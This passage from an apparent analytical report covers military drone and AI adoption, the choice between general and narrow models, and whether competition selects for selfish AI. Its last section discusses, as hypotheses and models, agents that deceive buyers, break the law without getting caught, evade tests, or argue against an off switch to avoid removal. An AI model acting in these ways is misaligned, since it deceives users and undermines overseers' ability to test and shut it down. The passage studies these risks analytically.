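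Russia's experience supports Ding's argument. Its armed forces were slow to train drone crews after 2022, so volunteers set up their own schools. One network, Project Archangel, opened centres in about 20 cities and ran courses of two to three months, where engineers and operators exchanged advice. In August 2024, the defence ministry created its own version, the Rubicon centre, whose instructors also fought and set up schools near the front. Russia made unmanned systems a separate branch of its forces in 2025. CSIS concludes that battlefield results depend on training as well as hardware. Ukrainian units noticed abrupt improvements in Russian drone tactics after Rubicon arrived, but Rubicon had also gathered many of Russia's best operators, so its courses were not the only cause.

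### Eight barriers in the US military

The United States has money, leading AI companies and orders from its leaders to adopt AI quickly. In August 2026, Steckler identified eight types of barrier that still slow adoption, and considered how an all-out war with an equally powerful country, such as China, would affect each one.

| Barrier | Example | In a major war |
|---|---|---|
| **Technical problems** | Marines fooled an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes | More money and talent would help, but the hardest problems might remain |
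| **Culture** | The Army treated drones as assistants to helicopters | Resistance would slow the early stages, then give way |
| **Bureaucracy** | A programme to buy thousands of drones delivered hundreds | Would shrink quickly |
| **Politics** | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring its Global Hawk drones | Would be among the first to fall |
| **Industry** | One manufacturer said building drones in America costs 100 times more, because of limits on Chinese parts | Output would rise, but shortages of key parts and high labour costs would remain |
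| **Testing** | The Fire Scout waited six years between first flight and clearance | Would speed up, but commanders would still demand basic reliability |
| **Integration** | A warship captain put off an AI software update during fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, unsure about using it in combat | Would remain highly complex |
| **Human oversight** | Pilots in Afghanistan in the late 2010s waited up to an hour for permission to fire | Some approvals would speed up, but people would still make them |

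The Replicator Initiative is an example of bureaucratic obstacles to adoption. The Pentagon launched it in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. It had no budget of its own, so it relied on the services' money and existing contracts. A committee from the services chose the aircraft. Most of those delivered by the August 2025 deadline were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each, while most of Ukraine's expendable drones cost less than $1,000. Replicator also gave units no new doctrine for using the systems.

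An armed force may keep a system that works badly, as the Army did when it paired Apache helicopters with Shadow drones. The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in wind and rain that an Apache could handle, and Apache crews were too busy to manage it as well. Some units left their Shadows at home when they went to war, but officers had more to gain from reporting success than from complaining, and the Army kept the project going until 2025. Steckler served in a squadron that the Army named its best aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the project. In contrast, a Ukrainian soldier told him, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it."

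An army at war has an enemy who exposes bad equipment within days, and a firm's competitors can take its customers at any time. A peacetime army, however, may go decades without a serious test. Competition between states can therefore produce large budgets and urgent speeches while removing few of the systems that don't work.

Steckler's list comes from his own service, interviews and case histories. He does not estimate how much delay each barrier causes, so it is hard to tell which matters most. His judgement about a major war is a forecast, though it has some historical support. The United States set up a board to direct war production within weeks of Pearl Harbor. But it rushed the B-29 bomber into production and lost more of them to engine trouble than to enemy fire. Troops in Iraq waited years for vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs, which suggests that a limited war may not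 create enough pressure.

The Pentagon is now attempting its own reorganisation. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's drone operations. It would be the 12th combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from several services (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Each service will also set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). A memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to start work (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

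Adoption-capacity theory suggests that the new combatant command could help, especially if drone specialists can reach senior rank without pilots' approval. But combatant commands generally use forces that the services recruit, train and equip. If the new command does the same, it will rely on the services whose contracts and choices held back Replicator.

### Orderly commerce and disorderly war

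Some systems may spread slowly because they are not suited to war. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, a 2023 article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that commercial success is a poor guide to military performance. Machine learning makes predictions, such as which route is fastest or what an image contains. These predictions are useful only when there is plenty of relevant data and people agree on what they want. Laws, technical standards and stable markets help provide both. A ride-hailing company, for example, has records of millions of trips and a clear goal for the next one.

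In war, AI tends to lack both suitable data and clear goals. Major wars are rare, each is different, and the enemy deliberately behaves in ways that the data do not cover. Allies, politicians and generals may disagree about what they are fighting for. The article draws on a list of eight conditions that favour machine learning, including clear feedback and a problem that does not change quickly. It finds that all eight are hard to meet in war, though tolerance for error is the easiest. It expects AI to do best in the military work that most resembles civilian work, such as logistics, personnel and medicine.

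The same concern arose in the 1980s over President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel because he thought nobody could make the software reliable. Its designers could not know the characteristics of the enemy's weapons and decoys in advance or test the system under realistic conditions. Programmers often fixed military software in the field, but a missile war would be over in 30 to 90 minutes, too soon for them to fix anything.

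The success of terminal guidance in combat is consistent with the article's argument. The pilot supplies the judgement by choosing the target, the software has one clear goal, and a long war with thousands of flights a day provides data and quick feedback. The article is less convincing about the limits of the technology. It treats AI as a set of narrow prediction tools, but general-purpose models now handle many problems that require broad background knowledge. Better models still can't settle a dispute about war aims or supply data on an enemy tactic that nobody has seen.

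### The security dilemma

Even if a system's value is doubtful, a state may buy it because it fears a rival will. When one state arms itself for protection, its rival feels less safe and does the same, and both may end up poorer and no safer. Political scientists call this a security dilemma. It resembles the two-firm adoption game, except that no court or regulator has authority over the states.

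Horowitz expected a security dilemma whether military AI spreads slowly or quickly. States would race in the first case because a rival's lead could last, and in the second to keep up. AI makes the dilemma worse because a rival's progress is hard to see. Suppose a system costs 2 units, and being without it when a rival has it would do 10 units of harm. Buying it is worthwhile if the chance that the rival has it is above 20 percent. A government can watch a shipyard and be almost certain that no aircraft carrier is under construction. It can't watch software in the same way, so it may put the chance at 30 percent and buy. If the rival finds out, it has reason to raise its own estimate.

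The dilemma also applies to the speed of decisions. An army that can approve a strike in five minutes can hit a missile launcher that moves every 20 minutes, which would escape an army that takes an hour. Once software has shortened the other steps, human approval may be the slowest one left, and a commander who expects the enemy to drop it has a reason to drop it first. This pressure is real but easy to exaggerate, because something other than targeting may limit the pace of strikes, as in the Iran war.

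### Are states delegating the decision to attack?

The best evidence of delegation concerns the V2U, a Russian attack drone with a range of about 40 to 60 km. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems that an operator could have used to communicate with them. Those intercepted in October and November had no modems but carried a computer that could recognise vehicles and people. From this and the drones' behaviour, CSIS concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous weapon in combat. In one reported case in May 2025, seven V2Us left their planned route, circled over a group of vehicles and civilians, and attacked. An operator may have been involved, because the drones probably still had modems then.

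Jamming explains the V2U's design better than a race for speed does. An operator can't approve a target for a drone without a radio link, so the V2U's makers had to either fix the target before launch or let the software pick it. Ukraine has faced the same jamming, but it trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and was still recruiting, because people still outperformed the available fully autonomous systems. Rivalry has led armies to automate navigation and the final approach much more readily than the choice of target.

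American policy does not rule out autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but leaves "appropriate" largely undefined. The Trump administration kept this Biden-era rule and ordered an update by September 2026.

One reason armed forces hold back is accuracy. Suppose an autonomous drone searches an area with 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 belong to the enemy. Its software recognises 90 percent of the enemy vehicles and mistakes only 2 percent of the others for targets. It will pick out 18 enemy vehicles and about 20 others, so more than half of its attacks would hit the wrong vehicle. A pilot who selects the target can prevent many of those mistakes. An army also has a selfish interest in avoiding them, since a weapon that might attack its own trucks gives it less of an advantage.

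Steckler argues that careless delegation would make it easier to start fighting and could speed up escalation. Two automated systems reacting to each other might turn a false alarm into a battle before anyone could step in. Delegation also makes it harder to hold someone responsible for an unlawful attack. He accepts full autonomy for some defensive tasks, such as stopping a missile aimed at a city, where people may die if there is a delay and the target is unlikely to be a civilian. But the line between defence and attack is often unclear, as when troops attack to push back an invader.

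*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* adds a political reason for adopting slowly. A state shows that it cares enough about a dispute to keep fighting partly by risking its soldiers' lives. An enemy that faces only machines learns little about this commitment, and may attack civilians or prolong the war to test it.

### The UN decision of November 2026

The main argument for international rules is that a state that restrains itself may still worry that its rivals won't. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons on 29 October 2026. The 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held a more important meeting in Geneva that November to decide what to do next. Peru's ambassador had proposed 30 days of negotiations over two years and a draft treaty by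 2028.

After 13 years of discussion, the UN arms conference agreed on 21 November to start developing rules on autonomous weapons and gave experts two years to draft a text. It did not decide whether the text would be legally binding (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). Diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026), which Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes to opposition from the United States and Russia. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a few states can block what most of the others want.

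A binding treaty would also be hard to verify. Horowitz points out that a Reaper drone flown by an algorithm would look the same from the outside as one flown by a remote pilot. Ukrainian specialists examined V2U drones that their forces had intercepted and found that the later ones had no modem. Peacetime inspectors are unlikely to get that kind of access.

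## Do general-purpose models displace narrow systems?

A firm that needs its manuals translated can use software built for translation, or it can use a general-purpose model that also writes code and answers legal questions. If firms increasingly choose the general model, many narrow systems will stop spreading well before AGI arrives. So far the outcome differs by field. General-purpose models have overtaken specialised ones in competition mathematics and much of translation, but narrow systems still score card payments for fraud. In medicine, tests comparing the two have produced conflicting results.

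### Acting is not the same as being general

The best-known argument about which AI systems will win is about whether they act on their own, rather than how general they are. In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that advanced AI could remain a "tool" like Google Maps, which works out the best route and leaves the driver to decide. An "agent" would also drive the route. The independent researcher Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete tools, for two reasons.

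One reason to remove human approval is economic. Waiting for a person to approve every decision slows the process down, and the delay matters more as the software gets faster. Suppose a program takes nine minutes to analyse a loan application and a clerk takes one minute to approve it. Removing the clerk saves a tenth of the time. Once the program needs only six seconds, removing the clerk makes the process 11 times as fast. People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where human players work with chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games.

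The other reason is that agents can learn better because they can choose what to learn from. AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from records of human games. It became superhuman only after playing against itself, which let it explore positions the records did not contain. Gwern adds that an agent can always limit itself to giving answers, so with enough data it should do at least as well as a tool. But Gwern accepts that agents are harder to build and can need much more computing to train. Laws and fear of rare disasters may also slow their adoption.

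But an agent can be narrow, and a general-purpose model can be a mere adviser:

| | Advises a person | Acts by itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | Software that marks suspected tumours | A high-speed trading program |
| **General-purpose** | A chatbot that suggests a repair to some code | A coding agent that makes and tests the repair |

Gwern's argument predicts a shift from the left column to the right, but it gives no reason to expect one from the top row to the bottom. A trading firm that follows his argument could end up with a program that only trades.

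Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a RAND report, merges the two distinctions. Its "Tool World" has narrow systems that help people work, and its "Agent World" has AGI that can replace them. In simplified notation, output in both worlds is

Y = K^α · [A(L + ωM)]^(1 − α)

K is capital, α is capital's share of output, A is the level of technology and L is the number of human workers. M is the number of AI workers, and ω is the output of each relative to a person's, ranging from 1 to 10. In Tool World, M is zero by definition. In Agent World, firms can increase M by buying more computers, while L grows only as fast as the population.

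The model's assumptions therefore almost guarantee that Agent World grows faster, as Sytsma acknowledges. The average gap of 3.8 percentage points a year depends mostly on how many AI workers a given amount of computing can run and how much society invests in computing. The model can't represent a narrow system that replaces a worker, such as a driverless taxi, so it can't show whether general-purpose models will beat narrow systems.

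### One model or many services?

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected advanced AI to consist of many services, each developed for particular tasks. Together they would do almost anything people wanted, and some would develop new services. Engineers would build broad systems by combining narrower parts. For example, a self-driving car that talks to its passengers would have separate components for vision, planning and speech. A stable product with one purpose is easier to test before release.

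Drexler's main example, translation, shows how hard it is to keep a service's knowledge narrow, even when its task is bounded. A translator only converts text from one language to another, but it does better with knowledge of history, chemistry and engineering. If many services need the same broad knowledge, training each one separately is wasteful.

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this objection with invented figures. (CAIS is short for "comprehensive AI services", Drexler's term.) Suppose a developer could either spend $1 trillion training a system from scratch for each task, or spend $999 billion on one general model and $1 billion adapting it to each task. Ten tasks would cost $10 trillion the first way and about $1 trillion the second. Firms in the vision studies saved by sharing a system for the same task, whereas here the saving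 comes from sharing a model between different tasks. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* still predicts that specialised versions will survive, because a large model costs more to run. A developer can adapt the general model to a task like translation and then shrink it.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak answered Gwern in 2023 with a different case for specialisation. He argued that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a huge fixed body of text without acting. A system could not take trillions of training steps if it had to act and wait for a reward each time. A small extra layer then turns the predictor into a chatbot or a trading agent. Barak put the predictor's share of the computing at 99.9 percent, but that figure is out of date because developers now devote far more computing to training that rewards successful actions. His argument supports a division of labour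 between tools and agents, but it doesn't favour narrow systems, because the predictor at the centre is as general as its developer can make it.

Drexler's update, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, written after large language models arrived, still describes general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. On that view, a translation service that runs on a general-purpose model is still a service. Whether it should run on one depends partly on cost.

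### When is a specialist cheaper?

Suppose a specialised system costs $200,000 to build and $0.0001 each time a firm uses it. A general-purpose model costs nothing to build, because its developer has already paid for the training, but each call costs $0.002. For N calls, the specialist is cheaper when

200,000 + 0.0001N < 0.002N

which is true above about 105 million calls.

| Calls over the system's life | Specialist | General-purpose model |
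|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $200,100 | $2,000 |
| 10 million | $201,000 | $20,000 |
| 105 million | About $210,000 | About $210,000 |
| 1 billion | $300,000 | $2 million |

At these invented prices, Visa, which handles more than 250 billion payments a year, would break even in under four hours. A hospital that reads 500,000 scans a year would take 210 years. A supplier serving several hundred such hospitals could break even within a year, so specialist systems depend on pooled demand much as the shared vision systems did.

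Accuracy can easily matter more than the price of a call. If a wrong answer costs 50 cents to correct, and the specialist is wrong 2 percent of the time and the general model 3 percent, the general model's extra mistakes cost half a cent per call. That is more than twice the price difference and lowers the break-even point to 29 million calls. If the error rates are reversed, the specialist never becomes cheaper.

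Some other considerations are harder to put a price on:

- **Delay.** A trading program that wins races by a few millionths of a second can't wait for a large model to answer. A translator of manuals can.
- **Power and connection.** The drones described earlier carry small models because they have little power to spare and may lose their radio link.
- **Privacy.** A hospital may be unable to send patients' notes to an outside company. It could still run a general-purpose model on its own computers, so privacy favours local systems more than narrow ones. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) warns that a specialist can also leak information from the patient records used to train it.
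- **Upkeep.** If the specialist needs $100,000 of retraining and repairs a year for three years, the break-even point rises from 105 million calls to 263 million. The developer of a general-purpose model does this work for all its customers, but when it withdraws an old version, each customer has to test the new one.

### Medicine: which doctors, which questions?

In one large test, practising doctors preferred the specialised system. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence, a language-model service for doctors, with three general-purpose models. The test used 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026. 149 American physicians compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialties without knowing which system wrote each answer. The table gives the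 share of comparisons each system won minus the share it lost, in percentage points.

| | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 |

OpenEvidence also led on source quality, completeness and how easily doctors could check its answers. But the company ran the survey itself, although the researchers had no affiliation with it. Only 1.2 percent of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed the evaluation. On questions from HealthBench, a public test, OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy fell to 14.1 points. GPT-5.5's low score may partly reflect the length of its answers, which were shorter in 83 percent of its comparisons. All four systems had positive accuracy scores when their own answers were longer.

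A study from the medical centre NYU Langone had found the opposite shortly before. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that OpenEvidence demanded the study's retraction, alleging an undisclosed conflict of interest and serious flaws in the method. The lead researcher stands by the results. Feng and colleagues point out that the clinical questions in that study came from an organisation's ChatGPT system, whereas the questions in their own study came from OpenEvidence. Each kind of system therefore did better on questions that doctors had chosen to ask it. Adam Rodman, a physician who uses both, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence and takes difficult cases to a general-purpose model. If many doctors do the same, both studies may be right about their own questions.

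Smaller tests also give mixed results. In *GastroGPT*, experts rated a model customised for digestive diseases at 8.3 out of 10 on simulated cases, while general models scored between 5.6 and 7.8. *Battle of the Bots* tested 15 AI tools on 126 questions about bone and joint infections, and OpenEvidence and the general-purpose Microsoft Copilot scored highest.

General models did better in Yan, Ji and colleagues' *LiveMedBench* (2026), which tested 38 models on 2,756 cases from online medical communities. Software turned verified physicians' replies into a marking scheme for each case, and GPT-4.1 used it to mark the models' answers. GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 39.2 percent. Baichuan M3, a specialised medical model, scored 25.6 percent, ahead of the general-purpose Gemini 3 Pro at 18.3 percent. The marking may be biased, because OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and the two top-scoring models. Feng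 and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers as a judge, though it had no marking scheme.

Much of the disagreement about medical models comes from mixing up two comparisons. *Medmarks* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they were built on, and found that the extra medical training usually helped. *BRIDGE* (2025) ranked 95 models on clinical text, and the best specialised one came 14th on average across medical specialties. Both results can be true because the base of a specialised model is often smaller or older than the best general model. In 2023, *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* found that small clinical models clearly beat general models that were given only instructions and a few examples. A medical model can therefore lose its lead when someone releases a better general model, unless its developers repeat the medical training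 on a newer base.

Narrow systems seem less likely to be displaced in reading medical images. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) found that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o by roughly 10 to 40 percent on several sets of medical images and text. But GPT-5 still struggled with mammograms, and the study concluded that general models could not yet replace purpose-built software for reading them. The comparison is inexact because the specialised systems were evaluated on somewhat different tests. GPT-5 is also more than a year old, so the gap may have narrowed.

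### Translation: a specialist made from a general model

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) holds an annual contest for translation systems, which covered 30 language pairs in 2025. The Chinese company Tencent trained a model specifically for translation, with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). It came first in nearly all the pairs in the automatic ranking. But when people judged a selection of the pairs, Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the leading group for most of those.

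*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that its automatic ranking could differ from a human one. The organisers used language models as judges, and developers may have trained their translation systems to score well with similar judges, so the organisers based the final ranking on human ratings. A buyer who relied on the automatic scores might have chosen a different system from a buyer who asked translators.

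The University of Amsterdam's 2026 translation system shows how the distinction between general-purpose and narrow systems is breaking down. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which covers all 23 translation directions in that year's contest. A language model translates each passage several times in succession, with an instruction to refine the translations. Language models then compare the translations in pairs and vote for the best. The service is narrow, but much of its specialisation is in the instructions and the voting.

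This approach can be expensive. With eight candidate translations and one comparison for every pair, each passage needs 8 calls to write the translations and 28 to compare them. At $0.002 a call, a passage costs 7.2 cents. A publisher might pay this for a novel, but a website that translates millions of product reviews would probably prefer a small specialised model.

### Competition mathematics

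The clearest case of replacement is the International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem contest for secondary-school students. In 2024 Google DeepMind entered two specialised systems. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. People first had to translate the problems into formal language. The systems solved four problems and scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. However, they took up to three days on some problems, while contestants had nine hours for all six.

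A year later, an advanced version of DeepMind's general-purpose model Gemini scored 35 points, enough for gold and more than the specialized systems had scored. It kept to the contest's time limits, and it read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary English, so people no longer had to translate the problems. An experimental general-purpose model from OpenAI also scored 35 points, by the company's own grading.

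General-purpose models replaced narrow systems less completely than the scores suggest. DeepMind had given its 2025 model extra training on mathematical reasoning, along with worked solutions and general advice on Olympiad problems. Specialised provers also kept improving, and the start-up Harmonic reached a gold-medal score that year with proofs in Lean. A formal proof is valuable because nobody has to trust the system that wrote it. General-purpose models can now write such proofs too, but they still rely on Lean's checker, a very narrow program, to confirm that every step is valid.

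Mathematics was an unusually easy field for general-purpose models to take over. Contest problems are short, so the cost per call hardly matters, and no competitor has private data. For a bank's fraud system, the cost per call does matter, the bank has private data, and the system has to answer in a fraction of a second. Weather forecasting is a poor fit for a model trained mainly on text. These differences make it risky to predict from mathematics what will happen to other narrow systems.

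### General models that call narrow tools

A general-purpose model can also use a narrow system instead of replacing it. It can run Stockfish to find the best move in a chess position, or fetch an official forecast to answer a question about tomorrow's weather. Claude was similarly added to Project Maven, which already used computer vision to find objects. The general model interprets the request and explains the answer, while the narrow system does the part that needs speed or precision.

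Whether a general-purpose model has displaced a narrow system depends on what one measures. Suppose 50 planners at a delivery company each run a route-finding program 20 times a day, for a total of 1,000 runs. The company then gives the job to a general-purpose model, which runs the program 10,000 times a day as orders change. The program no longer has any human users at the company, and a vendor that charges per user loses nearly all its income from the company, even though the program runs ten times as often. The model has displaced the planners and the program's screens, but it would displace the program itself only if the company stopped running it.

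But the arrangement probably changes which tools succeed. Planners may choose a program because it has clear maps and a familiar layout. A developer choosing a tool for a general-purpose model to call has more reason to care about price, reliability and precise documentation. Some suppliers could lose their business altogether, because a firm's general model can write a simple narrow program and run it at almost no cost, so the firm would no longer buy one.

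The two can also share the work in the opposite order. A cheap specialist can handle routine cases and pass the difficult ones to a general model. With the earlier prices, if the specialist passes on 5 percent of cases, the average cost is

0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.002 = $0.0002 per call

This is a tenth of the cost of sending everything to the general model. The break-even point rises only from 105 million to 111 million calls, and the general model handles the cases where the specialist is weakest. The saving depends on the specialist identifying difficult cases, and a fraud detector that gives a wrong answer with high confidence will not pass the payment on to the general model.

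### What falling prices would change

Cheaper general-purpose models make it harder to recover the cost of building a specialist system. But they can also reduce that cost by writing the system's code and labelling its training data. The table shows both effects, with the specialist system's running cost fixed at $0.0001 a call.

| Price of a general-model call | Break-even if the specialist costs $200,000 to build | Break-even if it costs $20,000 |
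|---|---|---|
| $0.002 | 105 million calls | 11 million |
| $0.001 | 222 million | 22 million |
| $0.0005 | 500 million | 50 million |
| $0.00025 | 1.3 billion | 133 million |
| $0.0001 or less | Never | Never |

If the general model's price falls by three-quarters while the cost of building a specialist falls by nine-tenths, the specialist breaks even at 50 million calls instead of 105 million. Falling prices could therefore produce more narrow systems, most of them small, cheap and made with the help of a general model. The case in the bottom row may also be slow to arrive, because better chips reduce the specialist's running cost too.

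The general model's expected future price matters as much as its price today. At current prices, a firm that makes 50 million calls a year would save $95,000 a year with the $200,000 specialist and recover its money in just over two years. If the price of the general model halves every year, the savings shrink to $45,000 in the second year, $20,000 in the third and $7,500 in the fourth. They total less than $170,000 over the five years in which the specialist is cheaper to run, so the firm never recovers the cost and would do better to rent the general model from the start.

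## Does competition also select for harmful traits?

An AI system can attract buyers and still harm people who had no say in the purchase, as when pricing software raised what German drivers paid for petrol. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) goes further and argues that competition will tend to make the most influential AI systems selfish, even if nobody wants them to be. He bases this claim on an analogy with biology, and critics mainly dispute whether people's choices among AI systems resemble natural selection.

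### Hendrycks's premises

1. *AI systems vary.* Many developers build them, and customers give them different goals and restrictions.
2. *New systems resemble old ones.* Developers reuse code, data and designs, and they imitate successful rivals.
3. *Some systems spread faster than others.* Firms and armed forces keep the systems that help them beat their rivals.
4. *Selection tends to favour selfish traits.* Animals that sacrifice themselves for others usually leave fewer descendants. Altruism evolves mainly between relatives or where animals can return favours, and Hendrycks doubts that either condition would protect people from systems far more capable than they are.
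5. *Safety measures may be too weak to prevent this.* Even if some developers are careful, others will take shortcuts and outcompete them.

Together, the premises imply that the most influential systems will tend to be selfish. Few critics reject the first three, which are the steps of selection described at the start of the report, but the last two are much more controversial.

Hendrycks calls a system selfish if its behaviour spreads its own information, such as its design, at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. His biological example is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes ants climb blades of grass, where grazing animals eat them and become its next hosts. The definition is so broad that it would include a driverless taxi, since Hendrycks writes that an AI that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. His warning about losing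 control depends on a narrower meaning, limited to systems that deceive people, seek power or resist shutdown, and evidence of job losses does not show that competition favours those traits.

One of his examples does concern harmful conduct. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the first one's options, plus some illegal ones. An illegal deal that earns $1 million and carries a 5 percent chance of a $10 million fine gains $500,000 on average, so the second company does better and others may copy its instructions. If the chance of a fine is 10 percent, the advantage disappears. Whether competition favours the weaker rule therefore depends on enforcement as well as on the agents.

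### Today's systems and future agents

Hendrycks is mainly concerned with future agents that act with little supervision, pursue open-ended goals and help to design their successors. His claims about existing systems are more modest. Other companies copied TikTok's addictive short clips. Models that learn from people's ratings can be rewarded for telling people what they want to hear. Developers also gave up designs they could inspect for better performance. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue followed rules that engineers could read. DeepMind's later AlphaZero taught itself to play far better, but the reasons for its moves are much harder to find.

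The move from Deep Blue to AlphaZero shows competition eroding a property useful for safety. It doesn't show selection for selfishness, because a chess program has no way to protect itself from deletion.

Self-preservation, another trait on Hendrycks's list, could already matter for narrow systems. A bank with two equally good programs will probably replace the one less deeply built into its other software, because that one is easier to remove. Programs that are hard to remove can therefore become more common without doing anything to defend themselves. A future agent might achieve the same result deliberately, for instance by persuading its owner that an off switch makes it less reliable.

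### A formal model of selfish agents

In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen objected that Hendrycks had put the chance of doom above 80 percent without building a formal model. Cowen wanted such a model to assume that people will copy and recommend AIs that please them, at least at first, and that few people want a ruthless assistant. He also wanted it to assume that people can give AI agents incentives, much as employers write contracts for workers.

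Hendrycks's paper contains a partial answer to the first point. A system that only appears useful can still spread, especially when it knows more than the people judging it. This weakens Cowen's objection for work that buyers can't check, but it isn't the model he asked for. Verbal arguments can't settle whether deceiving buyers brings a larger gain than serving them.

The study *From Firms to Computation* offers part of such a model. It uses the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average level of a trait changes:

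w̄ · Δπ̄ = Cov(w_g, π_g) + E[Cov(w_i, π_i)]

Here π is the trait, w is the number of copies that an agent or group leaves, and a bar means an average. The covariance Cov is positive when agents or groups with more of the trait leave more copies. The first term on the right covers competition between groups, such as firms, and the second averages the competition inside each group.

Competition within firms and competition between firms can favor opposite traits. Suppose two firms each use ten AI sales agents, some honest and some that exaggerate. Exaggerators close more sales, so both firms copy them more often. But customers start to leave Firm B, where most agents exaggerate. In Firm A, each honest agent leaves an average of 1.2 copies in the next generation, and each exaggerator leaves 1.4. In Firm B, which is shrinking, the averages are 0.6 and 0.8.

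| | Honest agents before | Honest agents after |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 8 of 10 (80%) | 9.6 of 12.4 (77%) |
| Firm B | 2 of 10 (20%) | 1.2 of 7.6 (16%) |
| Both firms | 10 of 20 (50%) | 10.8 of 20 (54%) |

The share of honest agents falls inside both firms but rises overall, because the more honest firm grows. If customers couldn't tell the firms apart and both stayed the same size, the same advantage for exaggerators would reduce the overall honest share to about 47 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate an effect that Hendrycks's fourth premise leaves out: competition between firms can favour honest agents when customers notice dishonesty and can leave.

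### Is AI more like a dog or a wolf?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the minimum conditions for selection, but deny that it will therefore produce selfish systems. In the wild, evolution works mostly through small, undirected changes, and no one chooses which animals breed. AI engineers make large, deliberate changes, borrow ideas from unrelated systems and have some idea of what each change will do.

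Boudry and Friederich think domestication is a better comparison. Dogs meet all the conditions for selection, but people control their breeding. Most breeders want friendly animals, so a dog that attacks a person is unlikely to leave many descendants. Competition to please a breeder can be severe and still make dogs gentler.

*The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025) extends the argument to markets and states. AI companies rush to correct chatbots that behave dangerously. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. Even hostile states want weapons that obey them.

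The airline example is persuasive where buyers suffer from a dangerous product and can recognise the danger. It is less persuasive where people other than the buyers suffer, as drivers did from petrol-pricing software. Boudry attributes the safety record of nuclear power, his other industrial example, largely to public fear and also mentions very strict regulation, so that example does not show that markets produce safety by themselves.

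Hidden traits also complicate the comparison with breeding. Boudry quotes Darwin's remark that people can select only "external and visible characters". Breeders can see that a dog bites, but a capable AI agent might behave well during tests and badly afterwards.

Suppose 10 of 100 candidate agents are deceptive, and a developer's test catches nine of them. One deceptive agent and 90 honest ones remain. If users then copy deceptive agents 20 percent more often than honest ones in each generation, because their results look better, deceptive agents will make up half the population after about 25 generations. Testing every generation would prevent this even if each test caught only 17 percent of deceptive agents, since 1.2 × 0.83 is just below 1. A weak test used in every generation can therefore work better than an excellent test used once. This supports the domestication argument, unless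 the agents become better at passing the test.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that advanced AIs would be dangerous if they "went feral", meaning that they reproduced and competed without human control. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in open environments. They warn that AI capable of Darwinian evolution may emerge soon. Boudry replied in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that such AI is further away than they suggest. He also quoted their warning that these systems could be dangerous long before they reached human-level intelligence.

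That warning is relevant to narrow AI because a program doesn't need broad abilities to copy itself. Computer viruses already spread outside their makers' control, although most do not mutate, so selection has little variation to act on. Most narrow systems are much easier to control than viruses. A fraud detector reaches a new bank only when someone installs it, so domestication describes such systems better. Domestication will describe future agents less well if developers let them design, choose and release their successors.

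### An AI race with safe and unsafe developers

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model selection among developers instead of among AI systems. Developers race in pairs to dominate some field of AI. Each can follow one of three strategies:

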